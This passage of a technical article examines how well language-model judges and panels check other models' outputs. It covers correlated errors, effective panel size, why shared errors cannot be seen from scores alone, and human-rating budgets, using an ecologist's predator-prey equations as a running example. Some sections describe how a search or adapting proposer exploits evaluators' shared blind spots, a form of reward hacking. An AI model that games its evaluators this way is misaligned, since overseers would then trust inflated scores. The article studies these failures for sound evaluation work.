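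The two rows are hard to compare because they contain different cases. A further test avoids this problem by having Gemini 3 Flash judge only Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could have fixed the error itself and in 72.2% of those where it had needed the comment to do so. This links the ability to fix an error to the ability to recognise the fix, although some errors may be hard for any model.

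The judges could spot the planted errors when the answers differed in little else. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original answer at least 96% of the time when comparing it with a corrupted copy, where the error was almost the only difference. Two separate revisions also differ in wording, layout and detail, and the judge seems to have given these differences too much weight.

Another language model checked whether each revision had fixed its error. Its mistakes could particularly affect the results for the large model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 faulty answers without help. If the checker had wrongly marked only 3% of those as unfixed, they would make up about 50 of the 205 selected cases, and the judge would have had no reason to prefer the version with feedback in those cases. The checker agreed well with people on a sample of the planted errors (Cohen's kappa 0.81),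 so the main finding probably stands. Its agreement was poor on real user conversations (kappa 0.24), so the results there (34% and 54% correct choices) deserve much less confidence.

### Two kinds of judge that repeat each other's errors

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined this with two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity. A decision model receives a text and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any reasoning. The paper compared them with three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same chemistry answers, essays, dialogues and other texts, which people had already rated.

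For each of seven collections with graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 verdicts on which a decision model was most confident and yet disagreed with the human rating. That gave 84 errors per decision model and 252 verdicts from the three language models on the same items:

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Share expected if errors were independent |
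|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected shares are based on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same human rating on the same criterion. They are high because they account for a common tendency to grade harshly or leniently. The three vendors' more expensive models did little better, repeating 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's.

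This left little to gain from combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the decision model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The system often cut costs by more than half. But with the three inexpensive models, it was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers set the confidence threshold with hindsight.

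#### Are the human ratings right?

An "error" in this study is a disagreement with a human rating, and people also disagree with one another. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 confident errors came from collections where several people had rated each item, and the raters were split on 62 of those 72. When five judges agree on a grade and the human raters disagree with one another, the human rating may be weaker evidence than the judges' grade. Rounding also affects which grades count as errors. In one collection of essays by language learners, 47% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two grades, and the researchers rounded them up.

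The raters may also have followed conventions that nobody gave to the models. They worked from each collection's original instructions, while the models read versions of the criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. Jev and the language models usually graded lower than the raters, as one would expect if the raters had learned to overlook minor faults and the written criteria didn't mention this leniency. The researchers call this explanation exploratory because they arrived at it after seeing the errors. It fits the Decider less well, since that model agreed with the raters on the essays almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

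Shared training could have contributed too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same model family as one of the three judges, labeled part of the Decider's training data. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what it trained Jev on.

An ecologist faces the same uncertainty if every evaluator rejects an equation she finds plausible. The evaluators may all lack some knowledge of predators, or her written requirement may omit a simplification that ecologists routinely accept, which she could fix by adding a sentence. She could find out by rewriting the requirement and having the same evaluators judge the equation again.

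### When judging is easier than producing

The usual defence of model evaluators is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, since each row, column and box must contain every digit once. A model that could not solve the puzzle might still catch an error in the solution.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this advantage in 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if a proposer kept trying until the evaluator accepted an answer:

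gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − proposer's accuracy

In the example with 20% errors, the gain is 14.1 points when the errors are independent and 5.7 points when their correlation is 0.5.

Lu and colleagues found the clearest benefits in four tasks:

- Sudoku
- logic puzzles called 3SAT, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions
- school arithmetic problems
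- problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students

The gains were smaller for common-sense questions, science questions and other tests of knowledge. Checking which river is longest takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. The gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication. An evaluator can check a matrix product quickly by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, but this test helps only if the evaluator uses it.

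The gains from checking were largest when the evaluator came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Among evaluators from other families, those whose solutions resembled the proposer's accepted more wrong answers. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the two older families. This explanation is plausible but not established, because a model can write such a phrase without carrying out a useful check.

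A model can still help check its own work if the second attempt differs from the first in a useful way. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several such differences. An evaluator that sees several attempts can investigate where they disagree. It can also focus on one claim instead of the whole task, look up a source, repeat a calculation, or follow a checklist that people compiled from earlier failures.

Jin and colleagues tried to create such a difference for medical images, where looking again at the whole image had mostly reproduced the original mistake. When a model's second answer disagreed with the one it had approved, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about what was visible in the image. The same model answered that question without seeing either proposed answer, and a fixed rule determined from its response whether to keep or withdraw the approval. This method withdrew 24%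 of the wrong approvals, but also 12% of the correct ones.

For the predator-prey equations, running the ecologist's check that a prey population of zero stays at zero is much easier than writing a good model that passes it. But an evaluator that judges from memory whether handling time depends on prey density needs the same ecological knowledge that the proposer needed to write that term. If both learned the same mistaken account of how predators feed, both will probably get it wrong.

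## What panels of evaluators and outside checks can correct

If one evaluator misses that an equation counts crowding twice, an engineer might average the scores of several evaluators instead. Averaging works well when their errors are unrelated, because one evaluator's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. But language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel provides fewer independent judgments than it has members.

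### The effective size of a panel

Suppose J evaluators score the same candidate. Each has error variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is r. The variance of their average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

variance of the average error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²) / J² = σ²(1 + (J − 1)r) / J

With n independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective size*:

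n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

When r is 0.5, five evaluators count as 1.67 independent ones and fifty count as 1.96. This count approaches 1/r as J grows, so no number of evaluators with this correlation can count as more than 2 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.18 and a ceiling of about 2.6. The first five models alone had an effective size of 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

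Kohli also tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating their error rates statistically. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and an independent panel.

Adding model families to a panel of evaluators helps more than adding prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online products. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent evaluators. It still did better than any single member.

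#### Effective size is not accuracy

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better:

| Panel | Effective size | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
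| Those eight models and three Gemini models | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few errors, but many of their errors were shared. Adding weaker models that made different errors more than doubled the panel's effective size but slightly lowered its accuracy. On 300 safety-related pairs, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was 71% accurate, compared with 68% for the three leading models.

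A panel's effective size also depends on which errors researchers count. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same kind of sentence task as Kohli. The panel counted as about two evaluators for right-or-wrong errors, but as 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how closely the spread of its answers matched the spread of human answers. They then replaced at most two members of small panels made up of the most accurate models. The removed models ranked among the top six and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, but accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the removed models had mostly repeated the others' answers.

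A single average correlation can also hide a group of evaluators that fail together. Hossain and colleagues built such a case by reversing reference labels so that answers supported by evaluators with a strong position bias counted as wrong. As they reversed more labels, the panel's apparent effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while its majority verdicts became less reliable. The case was artificial, but it shows that an engineer can't choose a panel by its effective size alone.

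### Shared errors and differing errors

The ceiling of 1/r is easier to understand if we divide each evaluator's error into two parts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels this way. In the simplest version, evaluator j gives the score

score = q + c + u_j

where q is the candidate's true quality, c is an error that all the evaluators share, and u_j is evaluator j's own error. If these errors are independent of one another, then

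variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

*Disagreement* here means the average squared distance between the individual scores and the panel's average. It depends only on u, because c moves all the scores by the same amount. Adding evaluators reduces the contribution of u to the panel's average but doesn't reduce c.

Compare two invented panels of five evaluators. Every evaluator has a total error variance of 1:

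| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Panel B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Panel B's members disagree nine times as much as panel A's, but panel B's average is far more accurate. An engineer who trusted a panel because its members agreed would choose panel A, the less accurate one.

### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

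No analysis of the scores can measure the shared part without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab's proof is short. Let e_j be evaluator j's whole error, and let h be any amount, which may differ from candidate to candidate. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Every score is unchanged, and so is every average, ranking and measure of disagreement calculated from the scores. (Formally, h has to average zero over the candidates, because the analysis treats a constant error separately.)

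For example, five evaluators might give an average of 8 to the equation that counts crowding twice and 6 to a sound one. The first equation may be better by 2 points, or it may be worse by 1 point and all five evaluators overrate it by 3 because it looks more detailed. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and adding a sixth evaluator with the same preference would not help tell them apart.

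An extra assumption can settle the question, but it may be wrong. Language models often prefer long texts, so an engineer might treat that preference as an error and remove it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test of this correction on machine-written summaries of 20 articles. People also tended to rate the longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79, so correcting for length lowered the evaluator's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. An engineer could learn only from the human ratings that the preference for length was mostly justified.

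### How much a search can exploit

A shared error matters more in a search than in a single judgment, because the search picks the candidate with the highest score. The selection bias for one score, worked out earlier for validation data, also applies to a panel's average. Afrin and Shihab show that when a panel picks the best of K candidates,

expected overrating of the winner ≤ b + √(2v·ln K)

Here v limits the spread of the panel's average error. If the errors are Gaussian, v is their variance. The constant b is any error that the panel makes equally on all candidates for the task. The bound holds because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors. On average, the winner's true quality is at most 2√(2v·ln K) below the best candidate's. This second bound doesn't include b because b doesn't change the ranking.

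The table shows the first bound for evaluators that each have an error standard deviation of 1 point and an error correlation of 0.5, with b = 0:

| Candidates | One evaluator | Five evaluators | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.23 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 48 | 2.78 | 2.16 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.63 |

These are upper limits, and the actual overrating is usually smaller. Still, the limit is higher for a panel of five choosing among 1,000 candidates than for one evaluator choosing among 48. A panel with effective size n choosing among Kⁿ candidates has the same limit as a single evaluator choosing among K. For K = 48, that is about 630 candidates for a panel of five and about 2,300 for an unlimited number of evaluators.

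The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The evaluators' scores are on a common scale, and apart from b their errors average zero over the candidates that the proposer produces.
- Large errors are no more frequent than a Gaussian distribution with variance v would produce. Measuring the variance doesn't establish this, because rare but very large errors can make the bound far too low.
- If the proposer adapts to earlier scores, the first two conditions still hold for each new candidate, given everything that has happened so far.

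The last assumption is the hardest to meet in a feedback loop. For example, the proposer may write more equations with two crowding terms because they score well. If the panel overrates nearly all of these new equations, its errors on them no longer average zero, and the bound no longer applies. Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude training in which proposer and evaluator change together.

### Tests with real evaluators

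Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five reward models, which are trained to score answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school arithmetic problems. The researchers used 120 of the problems for the final test. Only about 3% of the answers were correct, but 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32.

Averaging the five evaluators' scores led to a correct choice on 12 of the 120 problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also overrated the chosen answers significantly less. None of the other five ways to use the evaluators, such as taking the lowest score or relying on the best single evaluator, was reliably better at picking correct answers.

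In an earlier test with two small proposers, the researchers compared one evaluator with a panel of four, using a separate reward model as the standard of quality. The panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Overrating fell by 33% for one proposer and 46% for the other, but the loss from not choosing the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. A panel can therefore give less inflated scores without choosing much better candidates. These comparisons are rough because a panel may also do better by including a better evaluator.

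The diagnostic methods did less well. Afrin and Shihab designed a guarantee that doesn't assume Gaussian errors. To compute it, they estimate the panel's error variance from pairs of answers and add a margin for the uncertainty of that estimate. With 80 pairs, the typical estimate was 0.017 and the margin was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the resulting limit was no tighter than the range of the scoring scale. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

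### When the anchor is noisy

Measuring a shared error requires a reference from outside the loop. If that reference is a single stronger language model, its own errors distort the measurement.

Suppose the stronger model's score is q + η, where η is its error. An engineer who subtracts this score from each evaluator's score gets

(q + e_j) − (q + η) = e_j − η

The same η appears in every evaluator's apparent error, so it looks exactly like a mistake they all share. If η is independent of their errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the apparent variance of the panel's average error. It doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree, so their disagreement can't reveal it.

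Two anchors can remove this noise if their errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the panel's errors. The engineer measures the panel's average error, ē, against each anchor separately, multiplies the two results for each candidate and averages the products over many candidates. If all the errors average zero, the expected result is

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē)

because every term that contains η₁ or η₂ averages zero. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. One anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

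The independence condition is doubtful when the anchors are language models. Two anchors that share a mistake will still make the panel look worse than it is, but an anchor that shares the panel's mistake will make the panel look better than it is. If a stronger model also overrates double counting by 3 points, comparing its scores with the panel's will reveal no error. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. An exact test and a human rating are more likely to have unrelated errors.

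Reference scores that appear to be human may also come partly from a model. In the code-review project described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The evaluator's agreement with the full set is therefore mostly agreement with another model.

### How many human ratings are needed

A common approach is to have people rate a random sample and use it to correct the evaluator's average. Suppose repeated searches have produced 1,000 equations, and the ecologist wants to know what share of them she would accept. She rates 100 chosen at random:

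| | Ecologist accepts | Ecologist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 48 | 22 |
| Evaluator rejects | 2 | 28 |

The evaluator accepts 70 of these 100 equations and she accepts 50, so its acceptance rate is 20 percentage points too high. If it accepts 74% of the other 900, subtracting those 20 points gives a corrected estimate of 54%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points. Her 100 ratings alone give 50%, with a margin of about 10 points, so the evaluator's 900 extra verdicts add very little precision.

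Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that such a correction can save. With yes-or-no verdicts and any number of evaluator ratings, each human rating can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ratings, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. In the ecologist's sample ρ² is 0.32, so even with the best possible weighting, her 100 ratings could do the work of no more than 147.

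An evaluator can agree with the truth often and still save few human ratings. Suppose a proposer is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and an evaluator accepts 50 of the bad answers and rejects 50 of the good ones. Both are right 90% of the time, but only half of the answers the evaluator rejects are bad. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is 0.20, so adding its verdicts to 100 human ratings gives an estimate as precise as at most 125 human ratings would give alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving can't exceed a factor of two when the evaluator's verdicts are right no more often than the proposer's answers. In their tests with yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The saving can exceed this limit on tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing one.

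Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a way to plan the number of ratings in advance. If n* human ratings would give the desired precision on their own, and the evaluator rates N items, her formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings needed:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the evaluator's ratings can predict. If R² is 0.70, an engineer with 2,000 evaluator ratings needs 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. With the ecologist's evaluator, which has an R² of 0.32, she would need about 140. However many evaluator ratings she adds, she still needs at least 200 × (1 − R²) human ratings, which is 60 in the first case and about 136 in the second. She has to estimate R² from a pilot sample, and if that estimate is too high, the study will be less precise than planned.

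Collecting more human ratings where the evaluator predicts them poorly also helps. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 33 human ratings in the first half and 61 in the second, 94 in total. An even split would need about 101, so the saving is modest.

Other methods use the sample to estimate how often the evaluator accepts good and bad candidates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds these rates into a test of whether a model meets a required standard, and controls the risk of passing a model that doesn't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that an estimate corrected with these rates can be more precise than one from human ratings alone, but only for some combinations of evaluator accuracy and true success rate.

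#### Spot checks during a search

These methods correct an average, so the ecologist can learn from them that the evaluator approves too many equations, but not which of the approved equations are bad. The search also changes the mix of candidates, so a correction from the first round may be wrong by the eighth. She therefore needs to rate new random samples as the search continues, and to check the final equation herself.

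A small sample can miss a problem. If 5% of the approved equations count crowding twice, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them 36% of the time. She has to read 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading only the equations on which the panel disagrees would take less time, but it could leave out the ones that every evaluator overrates.

Human ratings can also help an engineer choose how to combine a panel's votes. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between a plain majority and three other rules, and their method chose the plain majority on all eight sets of factual claims. The labels are probably more useful for measuring how often the panel is wrong.

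### Which anchor fits which requirement

The ecologist's requirements need different anchors:

| Requirement | Suitable anchor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once prey reach zero, they stay at zero | An exact test in code | Time to write the test, then very little per candidate |
| The equations predict new data well | Data that the search has never used | Fewer data for the search, and new data once the results guide it |
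| Handling time, not crowding, limits the kills | An experiment that varies predators and prey separately | Field or laboratory work, which may be impossible with wild animals |
| Every constant can be measured in the field | A list from field workers, with a person to check unclear cases | Time to write the list and keep it current |
| The equation is interpretable and biologically plausible | Separate ratings by at least two ecologists | Expert time for every new sample |

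An exact test is the easiest outside check to reuse, but it helps only if some candidates pass and others fail. Afrin and Shihab also tried a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Their small proposer solved none of them, so the tests couldn't distinguish a good evaluator from a bad one.

Expert ratings take the most effort to repeat. If an ecologist needs ten minutes per equation, 65 ratings take about 11 hours and 200 take about 33, and a second ecologist doubles the total time. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess language models on executive decisions, describes further difficulties: the experts' work needs planning and coordination, another group would give somewhat different ratings, and later models are hard to compare on the same basis once the original experts are unavailable. An ecologist who expects to test new evaluators could reduce that last difficulty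 by keeping the equations she has rated, with her reasons, and never showing them to the proposer.
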